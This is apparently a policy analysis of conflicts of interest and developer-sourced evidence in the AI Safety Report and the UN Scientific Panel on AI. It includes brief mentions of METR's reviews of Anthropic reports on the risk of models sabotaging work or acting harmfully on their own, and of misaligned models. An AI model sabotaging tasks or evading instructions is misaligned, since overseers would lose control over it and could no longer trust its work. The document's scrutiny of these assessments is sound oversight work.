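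Organisations set different limits on funding from AI developers. FAR.AI, a non-profit whose head, Adam Gleave, was an informal reviewer in 2026, caps its income from commercial developers at 10% of its annual revenue, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a confidential panel to check evidence behind safety research. Academic members could not have received funding from a frontier developer in the previous 24 months, but evaluation groups could take part unless a single developer provided most of their money. The test for evaluation groups is lax, since a group that got 45% of its income from OpenAI and 45% from Anthropic would pass.

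However, a strict limit may be impractical. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that because there are few frontier developers, auditors who specialise in them may struggle to stay under limits of 10% or 15%. A higher limit may therefore be necessary. The paper also recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, and cites a standard for AI evaluations that requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. A register seems to suit the AI Safety Report better, because the report needs a few people who have tested frontier models, and a low limit would probably exclude some of them.

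Some writers used to work for AI developers. Girish Sastry, listed as "independent" in the last two editions, was a researcher at OpenAI and co-authored its 2020 paper on the model GPT-3. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, a writer in 2026, previously worked at Anthropic. A past job isn't in itself a conflict of interest, and it may make a writer more critical of the company. Shares kept from that job could be a conflict, but the contributor lists don't show whether any writer has them.

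### How good a design is it?

Much of the case for the design is that the writers can use information from a developer's employees while making the judgements themselves. The arrangement is also easy for readers to understand. A government official who reads that a safeguard often fails can check that no listed writer works for the company that built it. Readers of IPCC chapters with oil-company authors had no such assurance.

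The design also suits a report that must come out quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for annual assessments of the risks of advanced AI, led mainly by independent scientists, because a UN process would be slower and less technical. A team of about thirty writers under one chair can finish a draft without negotiating each sentence with companies or governments.

Separating writers from reviewers loses some expertise. Reviewers can correct a draft, but they have less chance to point out what it omits, and a busy company may send only a few comments on the passages about itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise for the UN's panel, with a separate advisory council for companies and up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The NeurIPS proposal for a confidential panel is closer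 to Bengio's approach. It would let industry researchers advise without a vote when no voting member knew the subject, and the panel would have to put their advice on record. The AI Safety Report could also require industry advice to be put on record, without letting anyone from a company write the report.

Because Bengio has the final word, his interests matter more than anyone else's, and no one is responsible for reviewing them. His well-known concern about AI risk is a bias in the IPCC's sense, and the usual remedy is to include people who disagree with him. He has done this to some extent, since the 2026 contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of many predictions about superintelligence. LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 to develop safer AI, gives him a modest interest of a slightly different kind, because an organisation that works on AI safety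 may find it easier to raise money when governments take the risks seriously. The 2026 edition lists this affiliation, but the chair of an IPCC working group would have to declare it on a form for other people to assess. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, has no such duty under the AI Safety Report's rules.

Asking contributors for declarations would not be difficult. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, discloses its authors' financial and institutional interests in the text. The research organisation RAND gave that disclosure to the peer reviewers and asked them to check whether the methods or recommendations favoured anyone with a conflict. Bengio's reviewers could do the same with a page of declarations from the writers. Companies would then be checking the interests of the writers who check their comments, and some of the 18 would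 probably be keen to do it.

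## Disclosure of interests on the UN Scientific Panel on AI

Unlike the AI Safety Report, the UN Scientific Panel allows developers' employees to be writers, so its readers have more reason to want to know what each member stands to gain. The Panel's founding resolution, 79/325, requires every candidate to disclose all conflicts of interest. This is stricter than anything in the published rules of the UN Advisory Body or the AI Safety Report, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures or act on them.

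### How the clause changed

Spain and Costa Rica led negotiations on the UN General Assembly resolution from the first draft in March 2025 to its adoption by consensus on 26 August. The second revision only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The third revision, of 24 June, made disclosure compulsory but dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived". They did not return in the fourth revision, of 17 July, or in the adopted resolution.

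| Text | Disclosure of conflicts | Most members allowed | Donations to the Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 2 | Encouraged | No limit | Voluntary |
| Revision 3 | Required | Two per nationality | Voluntary, made public |
| Revision 4 | Required | Two per affiliation | Voluntary, made public |
| Final resolution | Required | Two per nationality or affiliation | Voluntary, made public |

The drafts don't explain why the three words were removed. One possible reason is that a compulsory rule needs a clearer scope than a voluntary one, because nobody can list every interest that someone else might perceive as a conflict.

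An actual conflict, such as a salary from a company whose model the Panel is assessing, affects the work now. A potential conflict might affect it later. A perceived conflict is one an outsider could reasonably suspect, even if the member is sure it makes no difference. The final text covers interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", and the word "may" probably brings in most potential conflicts. Perceived conflicts are the most likely to fall outside the rule. For example, a professor whose laboratory depends on a foundation that also finances an AI company could honestly conclude there was nothing to disclose. The IPCC's policy and the ozone panels' guidelines both cover the appearance of a conflict in some form.

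The clause also calls for candidates to disclose conflicts rather than interests, so they have to decide for themselves whether an interest amounts to a conflict before anyone else hears about it. A company scientist might sincerely believe that owning the company's shares doesn't affect how they read a study. If candidates had to list all relevant shareholdings on a form, someone else could make that judgement. The UN may well use such a form, but the resolution doesn't require it.

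### What the resolution leaves out

The four-page resolution also sets up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN conference where the Panel presents its work. It doesn't assign anyone to read the disclosures, and it creates no conflict-of-interest committee, recusal procedure or penalty for leaving something out. It also doesn't mention publishing the disclosures or describe how the Assembly could remove a member.

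Governments were more exact about some other threats to the Panel's independence. They barred employees of the UN system from membership and specified that donations to the Panel should be public "in the interest of full transparency". Members do not have to disclose their shareholdings publicly.

Panel members have an ongoing duty to disclose their interests, but the resolution doesn't specify to whom. If a professor on the Panel accepted a large grant from OpenAI while the members were drafting their next report, the professor would have to declare it. The secretariat could do little with that information, because its staff don't direct the scientific work. The co-chairs could ask the professor to stay out of passages about OpenAI's models, but the resolution gives them no power to insist. A professor who told nobody would mainly risk being found out by a journalist.

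### Forty members and their employers

Candidates could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each place. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended forty candidates. The UN describes the criteria as expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, balance by region and gender, and the inclusion of developing countries, with due consideration for governments' nominees. The criteria don't include freedom from conflicts of interest. Guterres's staff may have taken the disclosures into account, but the *FAQ* doesn't mention it.

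The table classifies the members by the main post in their short biographies on the UN's *Panel Members* page.

| Main employer | Members |
|---|---|
| University | 24 |
| Research institute or public AI programme | 5 |
| US technology company | 4 |
| Other company | 3 |
| News organisation | 1 |
| Non-profit organisation | 1 |
| Not stated | 2 |

The four who work for US technology companies are Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. The other three who work for companies are Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank, Román Orús of Multiverse Computing and Awa Bousso Dramé, chief executive of CoastGIS. Nobody listed on the page works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

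All four members from US companies have research jobs, whereas most of the company members of the UN Advisory Body were executives. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* describes Barral as senior director for research and engineering, and Tadesse as a principal research scientist at a laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health. Researchers at this level are less likely than a chief technology officer to set their company's position on regulation, which makes it easier to believe that they serve in a "personal capacity".

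Nickel's job is closer to the Panel's subject than Tadesse's. Nickel leads research at Meta on the alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI, so he assesses the field his employer pays him to work in. Tadesse's humanitarian projects have less to do with disputes about the dangers of frontier models, but he may still own Microsoft shares.

The biographies also suggest ties that a declaration would clarify. Tuka Alhanai leads research at New York University Abu Dhabi and is a founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm. Piotr Sankowski, who directs a Polish research institute, co-founded MIM Solutions. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore serves on "multiple boards", which the page doesn't name. Vukosi Marivate, the South African professor who co-founded Lelapa AI, holds a university chair named after the bank Absa. The biography of Haitao Song, one of two Chinese members, mentions work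 on "industrial transformation" but no employer.

None of this shows that these members hid anything from the UN. They may have declared all their interests separately from their forty-word biographies. The list of members at the front of the panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) gives even less information than the biographies, with only names and countries.

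### The limit of two

The resolution allows at most two members from the same affiliation. This stops one company or university from filling the Panel with its own people, but doesn't limit the total number of members from companies. Employees of twenty companies, two from each, could hold all forty seats without breaking the rule.

The limit affected universities more than companies. No company has more than one member, while Princeton has two, Adji Bousso Dieng and Aleksandra Korolova. ETH Zurich also has two if Bernhard Schölkopf's second post counts. The resolution doesn't define affiliation, so it is unclear whether people at a parent company and its subsidiary would count as having the same affiliation.

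The limit of two members per nationality does little to limit the number from American companies. Four members work for American technology companies, but Barral is French, Nickel German, Savarese Italian and Tadesse Ethiopian, so none of them counts toward the American limit. The two American members are professors in Minnesota and Colorado. Governments probably wrote the rule to keep any one state from dominating, and it works less well for an industry that hires researchers from many countries.

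### Objections from Ukraine and the United States

The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but it put the appointments to a vote in February 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that Guterres welcomed the result and promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight". According to Digital Watch, the United Kingdom said trust in the Panel's independence was essential to its legitimacy, and the European Union also stressed independence and integrity.

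Ukraine supported the Panel but saw a potential conflict of interest in Russia's nominee, presumably Neznamov, the only Russian member. He works for state-controlled Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. These facts are already on the UN's website, so disclosing them again would hardly satisfy Ukraine, whose complaint is about whether someone with those ties should sit on the Panel.

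Recusal might have been a compromise. If the Panel assessed how states use AI to spread propaganda, for instance, Neznamov could have answered questions about Russian research and left the conclusions to other members. The same rule could have kept Barral out of a conclusion about Google's models. Without such a procedure, a government that distrusts one member can only accept or oppose the appointment. The second revision required Guterres to submit a "closed list" of forty, which presumably meant that governments couldn't replace individual names. Later drafts dropped the word "closed", but the final text doesn't describe how the Assembly could object to one person on the list.

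The United States objected to the selection process. The UN had published its criteria and the number of applicants, which is more than it did for the UN Advisory Body. But with 65 applicants for each place, criteria such as expertise and balance leave much to the selectors' judgement. Outsiders can't tell why one company's scientist got a seat and another's did not, or whether anyone was rejected because of a declared interest.

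### Who sees the disclosures

An expert's declaration of interests can go to the appointing body, the expert's colleagues or the public, and each can use it differently.

If a candidate discloses an interest before being appointed, the appointing body can choose someone else, or appoint the person and balance the team. Candidates for the UN Scientific Panel had to include their disclosures in their nominations, so Guterres's staff could read them before he chose forty candidates. The Assembly made the formal appointments, but the resolution doesn't require Guterres to show governments the disclosures. Ukraine may therefore have had no more information about the candidates' interests than the public did.

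Colleagues can take a declared interest into account during drafting, for example by asking for better evidence when a member who holds shares in a company defends a sentence about it. Bengio and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the EU asked how the Panel managed conflicts in practice, "especially given that many members have affiliations with major tech companies". Ressa replied that disclosures are "ongoing, not one time", and that when members worry about undue influence they bring it up and are "very transparent about it among the panel".

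This suggests that Panel members disclose their interests to each other at least to some extent. But Ressa was describing how members discuss concerns, which isn't quite the same as circulating everyone's declarations. A member who doesn't know about a colleague's shares can't raise a concern about them.

The Panel doesn't publicly disclose its members' interests. For company employees, the most important interest, their employment, is already public, so a published declaration would mainly add their shareholdings. It would reveal more about the 24 university members. If AI research resembles the social media research that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined, readers of the Panel's work probably can't see most of its members' ties to industry.

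Public disclosure also lets outsiders check the forms, as they can with the ozone panels' declarations. Because the Panel's forms are not public, its readers have to trust that Guterres's staff or the other members noticed any mistakes.

Members may not want their investments made public, and some live in countries where disclosure could be dangerous. Published forms could therefore leave out private addresses and the size of holdings. There is less reason to keep members' research grants secret, since scientists routinely list their funders in their papers.

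### Rules that the members make themselves

Unlike the IPCC, the UN Scientific Panel has no body of member governments to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy. Oweke, who represented the bloc of developing countries in the negotiations, attributes this to a disagreement between his bloc and richer countries. His bloc wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the Panel's administration, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the Panel. The two sides settled for what he calls a "vague resolution".

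As a result, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write and administer the rules of procedure. They are also members, so any conflict-of-interest rule they write would apply to them. Bengio, for example, would be deciding how much he should declare about his non-profit, LawZero. He might well choose a strict rule, but governments, which would normally have imposed one, have been kept away from the Panel.

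The Panel doesn't seem to have published rules of procedure since its first meeting on 3 March 2026. The fullest public account of its methods is the one Bengio and Ressa gave the Assembly in June.

Bengio said members had formed seven working groups. The groups cover AI science; uses in fields such as health and education; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; personal wellbeing and child safety; and management practices, capacity-building and reliability. Members ranked the groups and chose those where they thought they could contribute most. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no more say than other members. After a meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from every group formed a smaller team to make urgent editorial decisions.

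Letting members choose their groups makes good use of their knowledge, but it also tends to place company scientists where their employers have the most at stake. A researcher who builds frontier models will naturally want to join the group on AI science. Neither co-chair mentioned recusal, or any check on whether members had an interest in their group's subject, when answering the EU.

All members could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, which gave some protection. An academic in the human rights group, for example, could challenge a passage on AI capabilities that seemed too favourable to developers. This depends on members having time to review other groups' work. The members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, Ressa told reporters on 1 July, and most of them already had two or three Panel meetings a week.

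At the end of the process, each member could read the full text and sign off on it. A member who disagreed could have had the objection printed at the end of the report, but nobody asked for this, according to Bengio. He concluded that no single member can veto the majority's view. A Meta employee, for instance, couldn't have stopped a finding about Meta by refusing to sign.

But a member can soften a sentence without a veto. In UN Transcripts' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, Ressa describes how forty scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", with the most contested findings needing the most evidence and negotiation. This is normally a sensible way to treat uncertain claims, but it also gives an advantage to anyone with a reason to keep contesting a finding, because contested findings have to meet a higher standard. There is no evidence that company members did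 this. Knowing who had a stake in each finding would help their colleagues judge whether a doubt was sincere or self-interested.

### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the Panel for not demonstrating its independence. They include Virginia Dignum, who served on the UN Advisory Body when it recommended creating the Panel. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the Panel's report contains no declarations of members' interests. The report names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but doesn't state how much each gave, whether in money or in kind, or on what conditions.

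The resolution requires contributions to be public, and naming the donors arguably meets that requirement. But the names alone don't show whether the Panel could manage without any one donor. A donor who paid for the Madrid meeting, which Bengio called crucial, might have more influence than one who covered a few flights. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep funding such meetings. Having to ask for this money gives the Panel some reason to avoid offending potential funders.

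Tucker and colleagues say the missing information is not evidence of "capture", meaning control by the interests the Panel is supposed to assess, and they don't doubt the members' integrity. They object that the Panel implicitly asks the public to trust its members as scientists, whereas climate scientists had to earn trust through transparency.

They contrast the IPCC and the World Health Organization with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. They think the Panel should follow the agency and publish individual, itemised declarations, because the Panel itself warns about the concentration of power in AI.

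Their other complaints concern how the Panel reaches its conclusions. They object that it smooths over disagreement, noting only that "no member endorses every point". That statement is hard to reconcile with Ressa's remark to reporters that the report contains "the minimum we all agree on". Perhaps everyone agreed to release the text without accepting each sentence. They also question why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get more space than the harms of existing systems, and observe that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some prominent members. Under the IPCC's definitions, that would be a bias, not a conflict of interest, and declaring shares and grants would do little to address it. They are also concerned about the choice of evidence, much of which comes from developers.

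They propose five remedies:

- a published method for weighing evidence, setting priorities and reaching decisions when members disagree
- public records of the process, including meeting summaries and replies to expert feedback
- a clear account of competing scientific views and of how certain each finding is
- full declarations of interests and funding, with a standing committee and rules on recusal
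- pooled funding that no donor can tie to a particular output, and a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat

They assign the first three to the Panel and the last two to governments and the UN Secretariat. But most of the fourth doesn't need to wait for governments. Members could agree at their next meeting to publish their own declarations, and the co-chairs could publish theirs without asking anyone.

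A committee would be harder to set up. If its members came from the Panel, they would have to judge people they work with every week, and Ressa told the Assembly that the members "started as strangers and we are coming out as friends". UN legal staff could judge cases instead, as two legal experts from the IPCC's parent organisations help to do on the IPCC's committee, but according to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support. The best solution might be two or three outsiders with experience of such cases, perhaps from national science academies. They could read the declarations and publish their advice without taking part in the assessment.

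The firewall also responds to a real concern about who runs the secretariat. Oweke recalls that governments were unwilling to entrust it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to draw on other agencies as well. Staff from two other agencies eventually joined the secretariat, but the office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the work. Tucker and colleagues point out that the office has its own policy mandate. The UN responds that the secretariat's role is only to support the Panel.

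Publishing summaries of meetings, unlike publishing declarations of interests, could make members less candid. A company scientist might hesitate to criticise an employer's product if the criticism would appear in a public record, and a member from an authoritarian state might hesitate even more. The Panel could keep its discussions private and still publish its members' interests.

Tucker and colleagues end by disclosing Dignum's role on the UN Advisory Body and their grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The outlet, Tech Policy Press, adds that it has received money from the Omidyar Network. Similar disclosures of a few lines for each member would fit on two or three pages of a Panel report.

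### The companies' funders

On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation by Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. It reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The resolution requires members to disclose their conflicts of interest but doesn't require them to have none, so a member who told the UN about a funder has complied. The UN could admit that conflicts exist and still maintain that its procedure had worked, even though the procedure didn't make the conflicts public.

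Ties through a funder are also harder to judge than employment. "Financed" can mean that someone bought shares in a company, and so gains if it does well, or that they donated money. OpenAI started as a non-profit and accepted donations. A donor who received no shares has no obvious financial interest in the company's success, though they may still care about its reputation. A Panel member whose research depends on money from an investor in Anthropic therefore has an indirect reason to be careful about what the Panel writes about Anthropic. A member funded by a past donor to OpenAI has a much weaker reason to be careful about what it writes about OpenAI.

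These are the ties that the word "perceived" would have covered most clearly. A question about who has paid for members' work in the past few years would reveal them.

A stricter rule on employment wouldn't have helped, because the Panel has no employees of OpenAI or Anthropic. Excluding everyone whose funder has invested in an AI company would be impractical, since a few wealthy people and foundations pay for much of AI safety research. Publishing the members' disclosures seems the better remedy. Readers could then compare the members' funders with the companies' investors and decide which links matter, instead of relying on a newspaper to find them.

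### The Panel's defence

The UN's official defence is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any interest that could create a conflict. Its *FAQ* says this "helps to ensure" that the Panel stays impartial, which is a modest and fair claim. Guterres went further when he proposed the members, calling the Panel the "first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reported. That description is difficult to justify while the members' interests are kept private.

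In a more detailed defence to the Assembly, Ressa distinguished interest from interference. Governments, companies and civil society have a stake in AI and watch the Panel closely, which she considers healthy. The Panel has confidentiality arrangements to guard against interference, limits who can attend meetings or see documents, and restricts the roles of the people who support the members. She also acknowledged "the pull of a heavily industry-funded field" and said the members had felt it.

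These measures probably work well against a lobbyist who wants an early copy of a draft. They also address the EU's request that members' employers have no access to the deliberations. But most of them only restrict outsiders, and conflicts of interest lie with the members themselves. A member who owns shares in a company has a conflict even if nobody from the company interferes. Oweke adds that people have accused some big American companies of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research, so a member from one of them might feel pressure that limits on access would not remove.

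The preliminary report is better evidence for the defence. In Ressa's summary, power is concentrating in a handful of companies and countries, and nobody can promise that the most advanced systems will follow instructions. Employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft took part in the process that produced those findings. Their employers would probably not have chosen the passage on concentration of power. The warning about control is weaker evidence, because a developer may not mind if people think its models are powerful. A report can also be critical in general while going easy on a particular company or product, and readers could look for such leniency more easily if they knew the members' interests.

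The Panel has been at work for less than a year. Bengio told the Assembly that members want to refine their procedures and may set up a way to consult outside experts and stakeholders. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a permanent version of this, an industry council that would have included large developers, smaller firms and businesses that only use AI, with a separate council for civil society. The resolution's disclosure clause covers only candidates and members, so if the Panel starts to consult companies regularly, it will need to decide whether the people it consults should also declare their interests.

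Governments could require public declarations and a procedure for recusal in 2027, when they review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Panel. The second revision of the resolution stated that the Panel "shall be reviewed" then, but under the final text the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue, and is not required to. The current members, whose terms run until February 2029, are free to adopt declarations and a recusal procedure themselves before they finish their first full annual report, which is due in 2027.

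## When the evidence itself comes from the companies

Disclosure and recusal deal with the interests of the people who write an assessment, but in AI the evidence itself often comes from the company that sells the model. Even a panel of academics who owned no shares in AI companies would learn about an unreleased model mostly from its developer.

UN officials have tended to blur this distinction. The United Nations (2026) press release on the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report describes the members as "independent of any government, company or institution", although some of them work for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In the same release, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, calls the realities in the report "independently verified". But the Panel weighs existing research, so whether anyone independent had verified a claim depends on its source.

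### Developers' tests and the Panel's sources

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft have to pass standardised tests by outsiders. The members conclude that without something similar for AI, assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill". Their source for this is the 2026 AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs.

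They add, citing two Anthropic web pages, that developers set their own thresholds for holding back a dangerous model, with no external verification. A company's own documents are a natural source for its policies, but a weaker one for how well its models perform.

For performance, the Panel relies on a mixture of sources.

| Claim in the preliminary report | Source | Tie to developers |
|---|---|---|
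| The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months | Scale AI | Sells data to developers; part-owned by Meta |
| The top score on FrontierMath rose from 19% to 88% in little more than a year | Epoch AI | OpenAI paid for the test |
| The length of software task that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months | METR | Tests developers' models but sells none |
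| AI writes 75% of developers' new code | Blog post by Google's chief executive | Developer |
| People worldwide have adopted AI rapidly | OpenAI statement | Developer |

The last two are the weakest. The figure for new code is about "AI developers" in general, but the only reference is Sundar Pichai's post about a Google event. OpenAI's statement accompanied a $110 billion funding round, when a company has a strong incentive to present its user numbers favorably. The members acknowledge in a footnote, though, that no provider publishes comparable figures across platforms.

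Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå researchers who criticised the Panel for publishing no declarations of interests, also argue that its capability claims rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", citing benchmark scores and the doubling time as examples. They say the Panel can't call self-assessment a structural weakness and then rely on it without explaining how it corrects for that weakness.

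The term "developer-adjacent" covers a wide range of sources. METR is a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, and other researchers can repeat many such tests on public models. A doubling time from METR therefore deserves more trust than a percentage from Pichai. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the Panel doesn't explain how it weighed either figure. Readers have to check the references to find out where each one came from.

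The web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. The summary has no references, so an official who reads only Arabic or Spanish gets the claims without their sources.

### The box on cyber capabilities

The clearest example is the preliminary report's two-page box on AI systems that find and exploit software flaws. It is mainly about Mythos, an Anthropic model. When the Panel was writing, only selected organisations could use the most advanced models of this kind.

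| Claim in the box | Source cited there | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Companies launched a joint effort in April 2026 to use new models for defence | Announcement of Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
| A model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD | None | – |
| A model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg | None | – |
| A model turned known flaws in the Linux kernel into reliable attacks | None | – |
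| Security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20–30 a month to 423 | Mozilla blog post | Firefox's maker, which used Mythos |
| New models succeeded on 83.1% of tasks in the CyberGym test | None | – |
| The risks of advanced models extend to biological threats | Update to the AI Safety Report | Independent assessment |

The box has three references. Anthropic wrote one, and Mozilla, which had used Anthropic's model, wrote another. The third is an October 2025 update to the AI Safety Report, published about six months before the Mythos announcement, so it can't support any claim about Mythos. The four most specific technical claims outside the Firefox example have no reference. The members also miscalculate the rise in Firefox fixes, calling it a 1,000% surge when their figures imply at least 1,300%.

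*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, criticized this box within days of the report's publication. The blogger argues that the box relies on a closed circle of three documents from self-interested sources, and that its evidence stops at 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement. Some details are wrong. One of the three documents, a technical report by Anthropic, is cited elsewhere in the preliminary report but not in the box. The blogger also omits the AI Safety Report update, which is in the box, and Mozilla's post dates from May, after the claimed cutoff.

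The main criticism still holds up, because no source in the box comes from anyone who tested Mythos independently of Anthropic and the organisations it had given access. The problem is arguably worse than the blogger suggests, since the missing references leave readers unable to see who made the claims about OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux.

Outsiders can check part of these claims. OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux are open-source projects, so their maintainers can confirm that a flaw exists and how old it is. Establishing how the model found it is much harder. A flaw found on the first attempt is much stronger evidence than one found after thousands of failed runs with an engineer picking out the promising leads, and usually only the developer knows which happened. Anyone can run CyberGym, an academic test, but in the spring of 2026 few people had access to the model.

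flyingpenguin also accuses the Panel of ignoring contrary evidence. In April the security company AISLE reported that eight freely downloadable models had reproduced Anthropic's showcase findings, including the OpenBSD flaw. The blogger takes this as disproof. It wouldn't show that Mythos failed to find the flaw, only that a frontier model may not have been necessary, and even that depends on how much help the smaller models had. Recognising a flaw in the right few lines of code is far easier than searching a whole operating system for it. But the Panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreement, and a sentence on AISLE's result would have told governments that there was some.

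The blogger's proposal that no capability claim should enter a UN assessment on a vendor's word alone is attractive but probably too strict. In July 2026, that rule would have kept the Panel from telling governments much about Mythos, and governments had good reason to want that information. The members could instead have written "Anthropic reports that" and added that nobody outside the project had confirmed the result.

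### A count from the AI Safety Report

The 2026 AI Safety Report has no writers who work for frontier developers, but it still depends on companies for much of its evidence.

Bengio and colleagues cite 92 different works in their section on cyberattacks, and 32 of them (35%) carry an asterisk. The asterisk appears to mark company publications, since elsewhere in the report it accompanies documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 32 may include reports by security firms as well as AI developers.

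The asterisks are unevenly distributed. A table on whether AI has contributed to real attacks draws on 14 works, 11 of them marked. All four sources for the statement that state-linked groups use AI in their operations are marked, and a single developer's report supports the claim that an attacker automated 80–90% of the work in one intrusion. By contrast, three of the four tests in the chart of cyber skills come from unmarked sources, and three of the four sources on why AI systems went off track in long attacks are also unmarked.

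This pattern makes sense because a university can test a public model, but only the company that runs a model can see who is using it and for what. Without company reports, there would often be no evidence of misuse.

It isn't obvious which way evidence from companies is biased. A developer that reports hackers using its model admits that its safeguards failed, but it also shows that it monitors for misuse and that its model is good enough to be worth misusing. The assessment is suitably careful to separate confirmed uses of AI from possible ones, and it warns that incident reports rarely show whether AI caused a trend.

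The next section of the report, on biological and chemical weapons, has a chart that relies even more on company data. It shows how the best models score on tasks related to weapons development, and all its data come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The writers also cite an Anthropic document for a study in which models without safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, though the writers note that these had small samples and quickly became outdated.

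### Rules on sources without peer review

The UK government's principles for the AI Safety Report leave room for company documents. Because the field moves so fast, the principles allow sources that have not gone through peer review, in which other scientists check a paper before publication. The writers should still cite "only high-quality sources" and acknowledge the limits of the evidence where relevant. The principles don't define high quality or assign anyone to check it, so the writers decide whether a developer's account of its own model qualifies.

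The IPCC's procedures are more detailed. Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may also use other material, such as company and government reports, but the chapter team must first examine its quality and validity. If a source isn't publicly available, the authors send a copy to the working group's support staff, who make it available to reviewers on request. Blogs and social media aren't acceptable sources, and newspapers generally aren't either.

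Under those rules the Panel could hardly have cited Pichai's post, and it might not have been able to cite Mozilla's. But the IPCC spends years on a report, while AI developers often announce technical results on their blogs. A company may have replaced a model by the time a journal publishes an independent study of it. The Carnegie Endowment says that scientific rigour calls for peer-reviewed research, but that using only such research excludes the most current information, which companies hold.

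The IPCC's rule on unpublished sources would be easier to copy than its ban on blogs. Under that rule, an AI company that wanted an assessment to rely on an internal test would have to let the reviewers read the results. The asterisks would be even easier to adopt, because the UN Scientific Panel could add them to its next report without asking any company for anything.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

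A company can also let selected outsiders examine its evidence without employing them. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models with some passages removed, and it has repeatedly shown METR more than it shows the public.

Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The company argued that the risk of harmful autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also drew on the unredacted text and covers what Anthropic left out of the public version. METR thought the report generally represented the evidence clearly but wanted more analysis in places.

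In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic again provided non-public material. METR published an original and an updated review, and recommended the original because it assessed the report as METR first received it. Keeping the original review available is useful because a company that revises its report after seeing criticism might otherwise appear never to have made the mistake.

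Such reviews also save an assessment much work. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it covered three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A panel that has to cover all of AI can hardly examine every developer's case in that detail.

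Readers still have to trust METR for part of this, because they can't see the passages that Anthropic removed or judge whether those passages support the company's conclusion. But trusting METR is better than relying on Anthropic alone, because METR doesn't sell the models.

Anthropic decides what METR sees and could end that access after a harsh review. An international panel can't order a developer to open its records, but it can print an outside reviewer's conclusion next to the company's claim, and note when no outsider has reviewed it.

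### Do company members make the dependence better or worse?

A researcher who has built safety tests for a developer knows how the results can mislead. With Mythos, that person might ask how many attempts the model needed, whether an engineer helped, and whether Anthropic chose its best examples. Someone who has only read published papers may not think to ask all of these questions.

But academics know many of the general problems too. The AI Safety Report explains that a benchmark can overstate a model's skill if the test questions were in its training data, and understate it if the testers fail to bring out what the model can do. A company employee's special advantage is knowledge of unpublished results, which confidentiality agreements often forbid them to share.

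Having AI company employees on a panel could make their competitors less willing to share confidential evidence with it. Anthropic let METR read unredacted reports, but it would probably be reluctant to show them to a UN panel with members from Google DeepMind and Meta.

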